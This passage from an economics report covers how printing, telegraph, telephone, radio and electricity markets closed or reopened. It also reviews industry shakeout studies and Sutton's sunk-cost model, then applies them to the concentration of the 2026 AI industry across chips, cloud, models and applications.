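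Exclusive rights are worth little without a government that is able and willing to enforce them. England had such a government for printing, and the United States had one for radio after 1927. Western Union managed without one and needed only to keep Congress from acting against it. The link between national licensing and closure is also partly true by definition, because the strict test counts a national licensing body as closure.

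### Conditions that went with openness

Cheap entry kept web hosting open and led to dozens of new provincial newspapers after 1695, but it did not keep radio open, because a cheap transmitter was of little use once no frequency was available. In the 1920s clubs, churches and schools owned stations, according to Harvard Law School's *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires*, but radio closed faster than any of the other technologies that began open.

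The internet's protocols have stayed free for decades because no one owns their standards. But an unowned standard does not stop a company from dominating the services built on it, as Google did in search.

Where governments competed, printers and readers could escape a hostile one, as they did in the German-speaking lands and through Dutch and Scottish presses. American states also regulated electricity separately, but nearly every customer still ended up with only one supplier. A household could not buy electricity from the utility in the next state the way a reader could buy a book printed across a border.

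User-owned cooperatives brought electricity to farms that private companies had ignored, and hundreds of them survive. But many cities had sold or closed their own utilities by 1931, and some farmers' telephone cooperatives were happy to deal with Bell. User ownership seems to last where private companies don't want the customers or where the government offers cheap loans and power. It is less secure when a larger company can supply the same people at a lower cost or offers a high price for the business.

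Scott Woolley argued in Fortune that digital networks had broken the Cycle because they had spare capacity. This fits long-distance calls, which became almost free, but search became more concentrated while capacity was abundant. Capacity can also depend on policy. At the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 hearings, representatives of radio science and industry were united against widening the broadcast band. Some had technical reasons, but many also worked for companies that would have faced new competitors.

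The telephone weakened the telegraph monopoly, and mobile phones later weakened the local telephone companies. But a successor technology can belong to another monopolist or to the same one. Nonnenmacher writes that Western Union could easily have taken control of AT&T in the 1890s, but its managers preferred to pay higher dividends. AT&T controlled Western Union from 1909 to 1913, which put the telegraph and most of the telephone industry under the same owner.

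### What reopened them, and how long it took

Most reopenings combined a change in the law, a new technology and companies ready to use both. The table lists each reopening under the cause that came first or mattered most.

| Main cause | What reopened | Closed | Reopened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Internet, to business traffic | 1986 | 1991 | 5 |
| New technology | Telegraph, through the telephone | 1866 | 1938 | 72 |
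| New technology | Local telephone service, through mobile and cable | 1921 | 2008 | 87 |
| Law | Telephone, when Bell's patents expired | 1879 | 1894 | 15 |
| Law | Electric holding companies, broken up | Late 1920s | Early 1950s | About 25 |
| Law | Electricity generation | 1925 or earlier | 1978 | 53 or more |
| Law | Radio, through unlicensed bands | 1927 | 1985 | 58 |
| Law | Telephone, through the breakup | 1921 | 1984 | 63 |
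| Law | English printing | 1557 | 1695 | 138 |

Competitors succeeded on their own only once, when the commercial internet networks set up their own exchange in 1991. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* reports that no regulation governed whether or how they connected. The National Science Foundation, whose backbone they were bypassing, was not trying to protect a profit. By 1993 it was working to hand the backbone's functions to private companies, according to its press release, forwarded to a mailing list in MacLennan (1995), *GONE*. Rivals of Western Union and Bell faced companies with much more to lose. The Postal Telegraph Company never held more than about a fifth of its market, and MCI needed the courts before it could compete freely with AT&T.

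Reopening by law took more than fifty years in four of the six cases. Part of the delay came from regulators trying milder measures. Watzinger and Schnitzer write that the Federal Communications Commission spent more than 60 years using every available rule to encourage competition with Bell, but that period must include the work of earlier regulators, since Congress created the commission only in 1934. The antitrust suit against Bell took ten years from filing to breakup.

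Competitors gained market share faster once the law changed. The Independents had almost half of American telephones in 1907, 13 years after Bell's patents expired. *Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1998) reports that AT&T's share of interstate calling minutes fell from 84.2 per cent in the third quarter of 1984 to 50.9 per cent at the end of 1997, so rivals again held about half the market after 13 years. AT&T's traffic doubled over that period, but other carriers' traffic grew more than tenfold. Rivals' gains came disproportionately from people who made many calls, since AT&T was still the long-distance company for 63 per cent of telephone lines at the end of 1996.

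The breakup also opened the market for equipment. Bell's local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from AT&T's own factory business in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in Bell's fields with patents in similar fields where it was not active. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, even though Bell's own patents fell by about 24 per cent. Patent counts are a poor measure of how useful inventions are, but research spending in the industry also rose.

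A law can reopen one part of an industry while closing another. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up the national electricity groups, but it also restricted new companies that wanted to generate power and sell it wholesale. Congress did not substantially amend it until 1992, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1993). In radio, The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023) reports law professor John Blevins's argument that Wi-Fi might not exist if the Federal Communications Commission had not opened some bands to everyone in 1985.

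### Why six histories can't isolate one cause

The lists above contain ten conditions, four for closure and six for openness. Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and history provides only six. The conditions also tend to occur together. An exclusive right needs a government to enforce it, and a company that owns the only connected network usually has large fixed costs too.

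Historians also struggle to separate causes within a single case. Gabel and Weiman suggest that telephone competition ended after 1907 either because the industry had matured and customers wanted wider connections, or because the rival companies found it more comfortable to accommodate each other. They conclude that both explanations could be true. Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, gives more weight to predatory pricing, but says it worked because regulation and the difficulty of raising capital kept challengers from entering every market at once. Removing any one of these three factors might have changed the outcome, but historians can't test this because there was only one American telephone industry.

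Better evidence comes from comparisons within one industry, such as Dittmar and Seabold's study of towns where a printer had died, Pérez-González's study of power companies that the 1935 Act separated from their parent firms, and Watzinger and Schnitzer's study of patents. All three measure what happens when competition or ownership changes, but none tests why an industry closes, which anyone forecasting AI would need to know.

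## How often other industries become concentrated

The telegraph, the telephone and the other four technologies are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often an ordinary new industry becomes concentrated. Economists have counted the producers of dozens of less famous products, from zippers to jet engines. In roughly four out of five cases, the number of producers peaked and then fell, usually while output kept growing. Economists call this fall a shakeout. A shakeout usually leaves several firms in business, and no law stops others from entering, so it restricts a market much less than the closing of English printing or American radio did.

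### Forty-six new products

Gort and Klepper (1982), in *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations*, traced the markets for 46 products that began as major innovations, including nylon, penicillin, television and the electric shaver. They chose products that were new, regardless of how many producers survived. Each history ran from the first commercial sale to the early 1970s. A firm counted as leaving when it stopped making the product, even if it still made other things.

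They divided each history into five stages according to net entry, the number of firms entering minus the number leaving. In *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (1996), Agarwal and Gort later measured the stages for 25 products up to 1991. The last two columns give entry and exit as a share of the firms already in the market.

| Stage | What happens | Average length | Entering each year | Leaving each year |
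|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One or a few sellers | 10 years | 39% | 8% |
| 2 | Many firms enter | 19 years | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | The number levels off | 6 years | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | Shakeout | 17 years | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | Maturity | 15 years, to 1991 | 9% | 6% |

Many products skipped the third stage, but the overwhelming majority went through the fourth. The source of new ideas also changed. While firms were entering in large numbers, a large share of innovations came from inventors outside the existing producers, and newcomers could use them to enter the market. During the shakeout, more innovations were refinements that relied on the producers' private know-how, which made them harder to copy.

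Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, report that the 1982 study gave the number of years to a shakeout for 39 of the 46 products. If the other seven had no shakeout, 85 per cent of the products had one. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, collected new data on 31 of the same products, added contact lenses and video cassette recorders, and followed all 33 to 1991. The number of producers peaked and then fell in 26 of them, or 79 per cent. The seven exceptions were contact lenses, video cassette recorders, ball-point pens, combination locks, gas turbines, heat pumps and microfilm readers. Video cassette recorders were still fairly new in 1991, so that market may not have peaked yet. For the 26 products whose producer numbers peaked and fell, the median age at the peak was 25 years, but electric shavers took 5 years and outboard motors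 53.

Agarwal's 79 per cent includes some mild cases, because a slight decline after a peak is enough to count in her data. But Klepper and Miller (1995), who studied 16 products in *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United States in New Manufactured Products*, describe a fall of 50 per cent or more as typical.

The date of any one industry's shakeout is less reliable than the count of industries that had one. For phonograph records, the shakeout began after 36 years in Gort and Klepper's 1982 data, but the number of firms peaked after 17 years in Agarwal's. For styrene, a raw material for plastics, the shakeout began after 31 years in the 1982 data, and the peak came after 44 years in Agarwal's. A National Science Foundation grant summary (1996) lists petrochemical styrene as a product that had not had a shakeout. The first decline in the number of firms may also not be the main one. *Abandoning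 Innovation in Emerging Industries* describes a "mini shakeout" early in an industry's life, after which the number of firms rises again to its true peak.

Customers generally did well throughout. Gort and Klepper found that, for the products they had figures on, prices fell from the beginning, fastest in the early years, and output generally kept growing, though more and more slowly (summarised in Chang, 2007, *Non-Equilibrium Industry Dynamics with Knowledge-Based Competition*).

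### Cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin

Klepper spent much of his later career studying four American industries with unusually severe shakeouts. In his slides for a talk, *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, he called them "extreme cases". Because he picked them for their severity, they help to explain shakeouts but can't show how common shakeouts are.

According to *Science and industry evolution* (Buenstorf and Heinisch, 2018), the number of American car makers began to fall in 1907. It fell by 60 per cent within 16 years and kept falling, even though the Model T and mass car ownership arrived in the same period. Estimates of the peak number of tyre makers range from 178 in 1920 to 274 in 1922. Four of them, Goodyear, Goodrich, U.S. Rubber and Firestone, then dominated the American market for decades. Most television makers entered in the industry's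 first five years, and their number dropped sharply afterwards. The penicillin industry changed fastest. Its price fell by an average of 57 per cent a year, and the number of makers began to drop sharply seven years after the first sale.

### Why producers drop out

In Klepper's explanation, larger firms gain more from research because it costs the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a better process costs $1 million to develop and saves $1 on each unit. A firm that makes 2 million units gains $1 million from it. A firm that makes 500,000 units would lose $500,000, so it doesn't develop the process. The larger firm can cut its price and grow, which makes the next improvement even more profitable. Early entrants have had more time to grow, so they tend to win. Eventually prices fall so far that new firms can't make money at the size they would have to start at, and the smaller existing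 firms leave.

James Utterback and Fernando Suárez attribute concentration to the arrival of a dominant design, the idea behind Abernathy and Utterback's theory. Firms that chose a different design have to switch to the dominant one or leave the industry.

Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald argued in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* that a single invention can raise the size a firm needs to be efficient. Their example for tyres was the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine for mixing rubber. The date fits well, since many tyre makers left the industry in the 1920s. But other tyre inventions came at about the same time, including the longer-lasting cord tyre, which at first appealed mainly to truck owners.

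The case for a single invention is weaker for cars. Jovanovic and Tse say there is little doubt that the assembly line greatly reduced the number of car makers. Ford's moving assembly line dates from 1913, six years after the decline began, so it may have made the shakeout worse but can't have started it.

Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, tested the three theories against firm and innovation records from all four industries. They attributed the shakeouts to innovation that steadily strengthened some of the early entrants, rather than to a particular invention or a dominant design. Klepper was testing his own theory, and four extreme cases can't show that it also explains mild shakeouts.

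Some firms leave for simpler reasons. When many firms enter at once, many will have poor methods, and they leave when they discover this a few years later. Others sell to a competitor, as the smaller telegraph companies did, and deregulation set off waves of mergers among American airlines and banks. Jovanovic and Tse add that firms tend to quit when their first generation of equipment needs replacing, which happens sooner where technology improves quickly. Among the eight products for which they had prices, the zipper had one of the slowest price declines, at 4 per cent a year, and took 63 years to reach a shakeout. But electric shavers, whose price fell by only 5 per cent a year, took eight years.

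### Sutton's model: why a bigger market may not hold more firms

John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, asked why some industries stay concentrated no matter how large they grow.

Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product, and N equal firms share that spending. Each firm sells S/N. The more rivals there are, the lower the price, and in a standard model of competition each firm keeps 1/N of its sales as profit before counting the cost of getting started. Its profit is therefore

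S/N × 1/N = S/N²

To enter, a firm must first spend F on things like a factory or a product design. Economists call this a sunk cost, because the firm can't get the money back by leaving. New firms keep arriving as long as the profit covers F, so entry stops when S/N² = F, which means

N = √(S/F)

If total sales (S) are 100 and the cost of entry (F) is 4, five firms survive. Each sells 20 and keeps a fifth of that, which exactly covers its entry cost. If a sixth firm joined, each would earn only 100/36, or about 2.8, and none would recover that cost.

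If the market grows to 1,000 and F stays at 4, N rises to √250, or about sixteen, and the HHI drops from 2,000 to about 630. But if F also rises tenfold, to 40, then N = √(1,000/40) = 5, and the industry is as concentrated as before.

F can rise with the market because firms choose part of it. Suppose a quality improvement costs 10 and would earn a firm extra profit equal to 2 per cent of all spending on the product. In a market of 100 it brings in 2, so no firm makes it. In a market of 1,000 it brings in 20, so every firm wants to make it. Once they all have, none has gained customers from the others, but each has spent 10 more, and a newcomer has to spend it too. AI developers also choose how much to spend on training a model, so a growing AI market would not necessarily make room for more of them.

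This only works if customers care about quality and the quality comes from spending that doesn't rise with sales, such as research or advertising. A bakery that uses better butter pays for it in every loaf, so a large bakery has no advantage over a small one.

Sutton tested the idea in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. He compared products that gain little from advertising, such as salt and sugar, with heavily advertised ones, such as breakfast cereals. Markets for the less advertised products could be much less concentrated in larger countries, while concentration in the heavily advertised industries stayed above a minimum even in the largest. The theory predicts only that minimum, because mergers or a lucky early lead can push concentration higher in either group. Comparing the same industry across countries is a better test than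 comparing cars with penicillin, but food and drink industries are a narrow basis for conclusions about high technology. Sutton turned to research-intensive industries in a 1998 book.

### Lasers: no shakeout for 35 years

The laser industry shows what can hold off a shakeout. Commercial producers entered the American market within a few years of the first working laser in 1960, and their number was still rising in 1994. Klepper and Thompson (2003), in *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure*, attribute this to submarkets. Early lasers differed in wavelength and power, so a customer who needed one kind could seldom use another. New uses kept appearing, and a newcomer could serve one of them without competing with established producers. The 464 firms in their data made an average of only 1.36 types in their first year. Firms that made a single type left the industry at a rate of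 15 per cent a year, against 8 per cent for firms that made three.

Sutton's formula shows how much this matters. If the market of 1,000 is split into ten separate markets of 100, each with an entry cost of 4, each has room for five firms, or fifty in total if every firm serves only one market. Once a new design can do all ten jobs, the fifty firms compete in a single market of 1,000, which has room for about sixteen at the same entry cost. If they then start a research race that raises the entry cost to 40, only five will be left, even though customers spend as much as before.

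Something like this seems to have happened. In the late 1980s, a more versatile kind of solid-state laser, powered by small semiconductor lasers, began to replace several older types. In *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution*, Ajay Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper modeled separate submarkets fusing in this way and tested the model on data covering all the American producers. In 1996, the National Science Foundation began funding research into why the laser industry had not had a shakeout, but the number of American producers then fell by about half, from 172 that year to 87 in 2007.

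Buenstorf and Heinisch followed the 184 firms that made lasers in Germany between 1964 and 2013 and found that the number of producers levelled off in the late 1990s rather than falling, because new firms replaced those that left. They attribute this partly to university start-ups, which became more competitive after Germany reformed its support for them around 2000. The same technology was available in Germany and the United States, so technology alone can't have determined the outcome. But German and American producers sell many of their lasers to the same customers abroad, so the German case doesn't reliably show what would have happened without the new design.

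### Comparison with the famous cases

All six famous technologies passed the loose test, in which some important layer became concentrated, and about 80 to 85 per cent of ordinary products had a shakeout. These figures aren't comparable, because a shakeout is a fall in the number of producers, while concentration also depends on their market shares. If the 172 American laser makers of 1996 had been equal in size, their HHI would have been 58 before the shakeout and 115 after it. Real firms are unequal, so the true figures were higher, but a market can lose half its producers and still have dozens of competitors. We therefore can't tell from producer counts how many of the 46 products would have passed even the loose test.

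The gap is probably much wider on the strict test of national control over access, which four of the six famous cases passed. Even the tyre industry, one of Klepper's extreme cases, ended up with four dominant, competing firms, and nobody needed their permission to make a tyre. Most of the 46 products had no equivalent of a radio licence or of the telephone network, which made rivals depend on Bell's wires. If AI belongs with manufactured products, we should therefore expect fewer producers but not a single controller, though if it belongs with networks, the evidence comes from a much smaller and more selective set of cases.

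New firms never stopped entering most of these markets. In an average year of a shakeout, the number of entrants equalled 5 per cent of existing firms. At maturity the figure was 9 per cent, which was higher than the exit rate. Many of the entrants were probably small, and in Klepper's model a late entrant can't expect to catch the leaders. So the law still allowed entry, but this may have been of little use to a firm that wanted to compete for most of the market.

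The size of a shakeout is also hard to predict from the average. Klepper and Graddy's *The Evolution of New Industries and the Determinants of Market Structure* (1990) describes "enormous variation across new industries" in how fast and how severely the pattern develops. Mature industries also keep changing. Klepper's *Industry Life Cycles* (1997) finds that the standard account describes the early decades of many industries well but misses regular patterns in older ones. Across the American economy, concentration and mark-ups have risen since the 1970s, long after most of the industries involved had their shakeouts.

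Leaders have sometimes lost their position after decades. The four tyre companies led the American market for more than sixty years, until the radial tyre arrived. European firms had developed it for owners of small cars, and when American drivers adopted it, foreign companies bought all the leaders except Goodyear. The leading makers of computer disk drives changed three times. Each time, a smaller drive first made for a new kind of machine, such as the personal computer or the laptop, improved enough to take over much of the older market.

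## How concentrated the AI industry is, and what pushes it each way

At the end of 2026, the AI industry is most concentrated in chips and chipmaking equipment, which its customers rarely see. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another designs most of the chips that run AI. Customers can still choose among models from a dozen or more developers. Rising training costs could reduce that choice, but so far models that anyone can download have preserved it, though they are usually a few months behind the best ones.

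### How open the start was

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Two years later OpenAI released the full parameters of GPT-2, then one of the best text generators. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the parameters, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, lists training compute for most of the downloadable models in its May 2026 comparison but for only a few of the closed ones.

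Universities also fell behind. Companies produced 60 per cent of notable new models in 2023 and nearly 90 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Access to finished models widened over the same years. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and Chinese developers followed. OpenAI, by then the standard example of a closed company, released open-weight models again in August 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text. AI therefore began much as printing did, legally open to anyone but expensive in practice. Developers have since stopped sharing how they build the best models.

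### From chip-making machines to the cloud

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of the industry's layers with the HHI. American antitrust agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table uses Akimitsu's figures for machines, packaging, memory and models. The HHIs for chips and cloud services are calculated from company shares reported in a graphic on the data site Voronoi and in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

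| Layer | Leading firms | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV chip-making machines | ASML | 2025 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC | 2025 | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2025 | 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips, by computing power shipped | Nvidia, Google | Late 2025 | 66% | About 4,800 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Third quarter 2026 | 26% | About 1,350 |
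| Models, by use on OpenRouter | About a dozen developers | July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, so that market's HHI is 10,000. A challenger would have to match a company that spends €4.7 billion a year on research and buys from 5,100 suppliers, according to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*. Customers already have to wait. At the end of 2025, ASML had unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, more than its sales of €32.7 billion that year (ASML, 2026).

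A monopoly this far up the chain has little effect on the price of AI. Akimitsu explains that when an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If packaging made up a tenth of the cost of an AI chip, doubling the price of packaging would add a tenth to the cost of the chip. The greater risk is that a sole supplier stops delivering, as China did in 2024 when it banned exports to the United States of gallium, a metal needed to make chips.

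Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips range from 66 to 90 per cent. The lowest measures share by computing power and includes the chips that Google designs for its own data centres. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news article on Nvidia's challengers, gives about 90 per cent, which implies an HHI of at least 8,100. This figure probably leaves out most of the chips that Google and Amazon keep. It is more realistic for a start-up that wants to buy chips, but one that only wants to rent computing power can use Google's chips. All these figures are uncertain because most chip companies do not disclose their sales, so Epoch AI has to estimate them, often from revenue.

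Nvidia charges around $30,000 for its best chips and has a profit margin of about 75 per cent, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's, which gives rivals a strong reason to compete. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs for AI chips, Google and Amazon have begun selling theirs to outsiders, and OpenAI is developing one with the chip company Broadcom. A higher HHI does not always mean higher profits, since ASML has no competitor, yet its gross margin is 53 per cent.

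So far these efforts have had a limited effect. AMD, Nvidia's closest traditional rival, more than doubled its data-centre revenue to $6.7 billion in a quarter, but Nvidia's had reached $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia's products. Many start-ups hoped to find an opening in inference, the work of running a trained model, but Nvidia is gaining there too, according to Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*. China is the main exception. American export controls have partly shut Nvidia out, and Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese designers now have more than half of the market. Even there, developers prefer Nvidia for training their best models, according to Li (2026),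 in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

Cloud computing is easier to enter. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26 per cent of this, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Their combined share rose from 61 to 63 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since returned to 61 per cent. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, went from almost nothing to the top ten in two years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic joined the top ten in 2026. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

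Synergy's figures cover every kind of cloud service, including storage and ordinary web hosting. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

### Models and applications

The HHI of 1,149 for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models from one account. No company's models had as much as a fifth of the traffic in July 2026. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. It misses people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and its customers use it partly because they want to switch between models. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of the traffic, which is unlikely to be their share of AI use worldwide.

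Concentration looks different when measured by computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If Google's and Meta's AI laboratories each used a little under half of their parent company's chips, or about 1.9 million and 1.1 million, the HHI for these five developers would be about 2,300, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. Adding Chinese developers would lower it. A fair estimate for the companies that build the best models probably lies between this figure and OpenRouter's.

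No developer had a clear lead in quality in the spring of 2026. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, and the margins of error were wider than the differences. xAI, founded in 2023, built some of the world's largest data centres within two years. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, but the company was back near the front a year later. A newcomer can therefore still reach the leading group if it has billions of dollars.

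Concentration by country is much higher. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 3,000 for 2023 and 5,500 for the first seven months of 2026, though the later figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in the sample and American organisations released 68.

Applications are the products people use, from general chatbots to tools for lawyers. A single market share for this layer would mean little, because a coding tool and a legal assistant don't compete for the same customers. Entry is cheap because a newcomer can rent a model instead of training one. Its competitors can do the same, and Wang and Chen describe many application companies as making thin profits. Application companies also depend on suppliers that sell applications themselves. An independent legal assistant built on OpenAI's models competes with ChatGPT, much as MCI's long-distance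 service competed with AT&T's while relying on AT&T's local wires. But MCI had no other network to turn to, while the legal assistant can switch to Google's models or an open-weight model.

### Training costs and the room for competitors

In Sutton's formula, N = √(S/F), the number of firms a market can support (N) depends on customer spending (S) and the sunk cost each firm must pay to compete (F). If F grows faster than S, N falls.

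The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the amount a dollar buys has risen by about 30 per cent a year. The cost of a leading training run therefore grows by roughly 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 to 5 ÷ 1.3 = 3.8 times a year. OpenAI's total spending on computing is growing at a similar rate, from about $16 billion in 2025 to a planned $50 billion in 2026. Customers would have to more than triple their spending every year for the market to support the same number of developers, N. If spending only doubled each year while the cost tripled, N would be multiplied by √(2/3), or about 0.82, each year, so five firms would become four within a year and fewer than three after three years.

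At least one company's revenue has kept up. Anthropic's grew about tenfold in 2025. Its annualised revenue (a month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and had reportedly reached about $45 billion by May. If the whole market had grown tenfold while costs tripled, N would have risen by 80 per cent. But Anthropic was the fastest-growing large developer and may have taken customers from others, so the market grew by less. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic's growth rate in early 2026 was almost certainly unsustainable.

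The figures for F are also uncertain because the companies seldom publish how much of their computing bill goes to research and training, the only parts that count towards F. OpenAI's bill, for example, includes the cost of answering customers' questions, which rises with sales and so is not a sunk cost.

Followers also pay much less than leaders. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power as training GPT-5. If every firm could enter at an eleventh of the cost, the market would have room for about 3.3 (√11) times as many firms. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and a follower's market is smaller because it sells to customers who will accept slightly older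 quality. Even so, one value of F can't describe both groups. The formula implies a handful of leading firms and a larger number of followers, which roughly matches the market.

Costs can't keep growing at this rate for long. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the available chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply. F would then rise more slowly, which leaves room for more firms if sales keep growing. But a newcomer would have to outbid the leaders for chips.

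### What keeps customers with one supplier

A chatbot has no network effect like the telephone's, since a user gains little from having friends on the same one. Businesses can usually change models quickly, because many developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, but they risk losing the work they have put into instructions, tests and extra training.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled an established developer that sets its price and decides how open to make its model. A business adapts the model for its own users, and a rival model then arrives. The developer finds it much harder to keep the business as a customer if experience with the old model carries over to the new one. Suppose a company has spent $300,000 on adaptation. If all of that is specific to one model, the company will switch only if a rival saves it more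 than $300,000. If 80 per cent carries over, a saving of just over $60,000 is enough. Xu and colleagues add that a developer which owns the business avoids this problem but ties the business to its own model, even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

Anthropic's growth suggests that lock-in among businesses was weak in early 2026. Much of its new revenue came from customers buying more AI in general, but many of them must have been able to choose Anthropic over their existing suppliers.

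Consumers may find it harder to switch AI providers over time. An assistant that remembers years of conversations is more useful than a new one, and a personal agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank card takes time to set up and trust. Anyone who switches has to grant those permissions again and tell the new assistant what the old one had learned. A rule that let people take their records with them would make switching easier, as Let's Encrypt made it cheaper to secure a website.

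Default placement closed search to rivals, and it could do the same to chatbots. Google controls Android and Chrome, so it can put its Gemini assistant in front of billions of people. The US court order in the Google search case bars exclusive deals for Gemini but doesn't stop Google from promoting it in its own products. Chatbot conversations probably improve a model, but less than queries improved Google's search results. Models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai came close to the best closed models with far fewer users than ChatGPT.

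### Computing contracts and exclusive rights

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. These cloud companies also supply most of both developers' computing power. Google holds more AI computing power than any other company, mostly on chips it designed itself. It trains its own models, rents capacity to others and invests in a competitor. Bell was in a similar position when it owned the local wires that MCI needed.

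Bell could refuse to connect a rival because nobody else had local wires, but several companies now compete to rent out AI chips. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre owned by its direct rival xAI. OpenAI, once dependent on Microsoft, has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. A cloud company that cut off one of these developers would lose a very large customer to a competitor.

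Smaller developers are more vulnerable to tight supplies of computing capacity. Large contracts reserve capacity years ahead, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Nvidia has also secured much of TSMC's most advanced production. Unlike Samuel Insull's exclusive right to buy generators, these agreements don't bar other buyers, but newcomers may have to pay more or wait longer.

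Legal rights do less to concentrate the AI industry than they did to concentrate printing or the telephone industry. Developers pay publishers and websites for training data, but the sellers usually want several buyers. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. Such licences raise the cost of entry but don't reserve the material for one company. If courts required a licence for every copyrighted text, F would rise and the richest developers would find it easiest to pay.

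OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers also forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing one. This practice, known as distillation, can help a follower catch up at lower cost, because it can use the leader's answers as training data. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. The ban is weaker than Bell's patent, which bound everyone in the country, because a contract binds only those who accept it. A developer also has to spot the copying among millions of ordinary requests and then enforce its terms, often abroad.

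### The lag between open and closed models

Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, so it matters how far these models lag behind closed ones. The usual measure is the time between an open model's release and when a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to an index built from difficult tests. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in quality is large, if closed models have just improved quickly.

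Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its measurements since 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills, which include finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's figures.

| Measured by | Date | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
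|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Several separate tasks | 5 to 22 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General index | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

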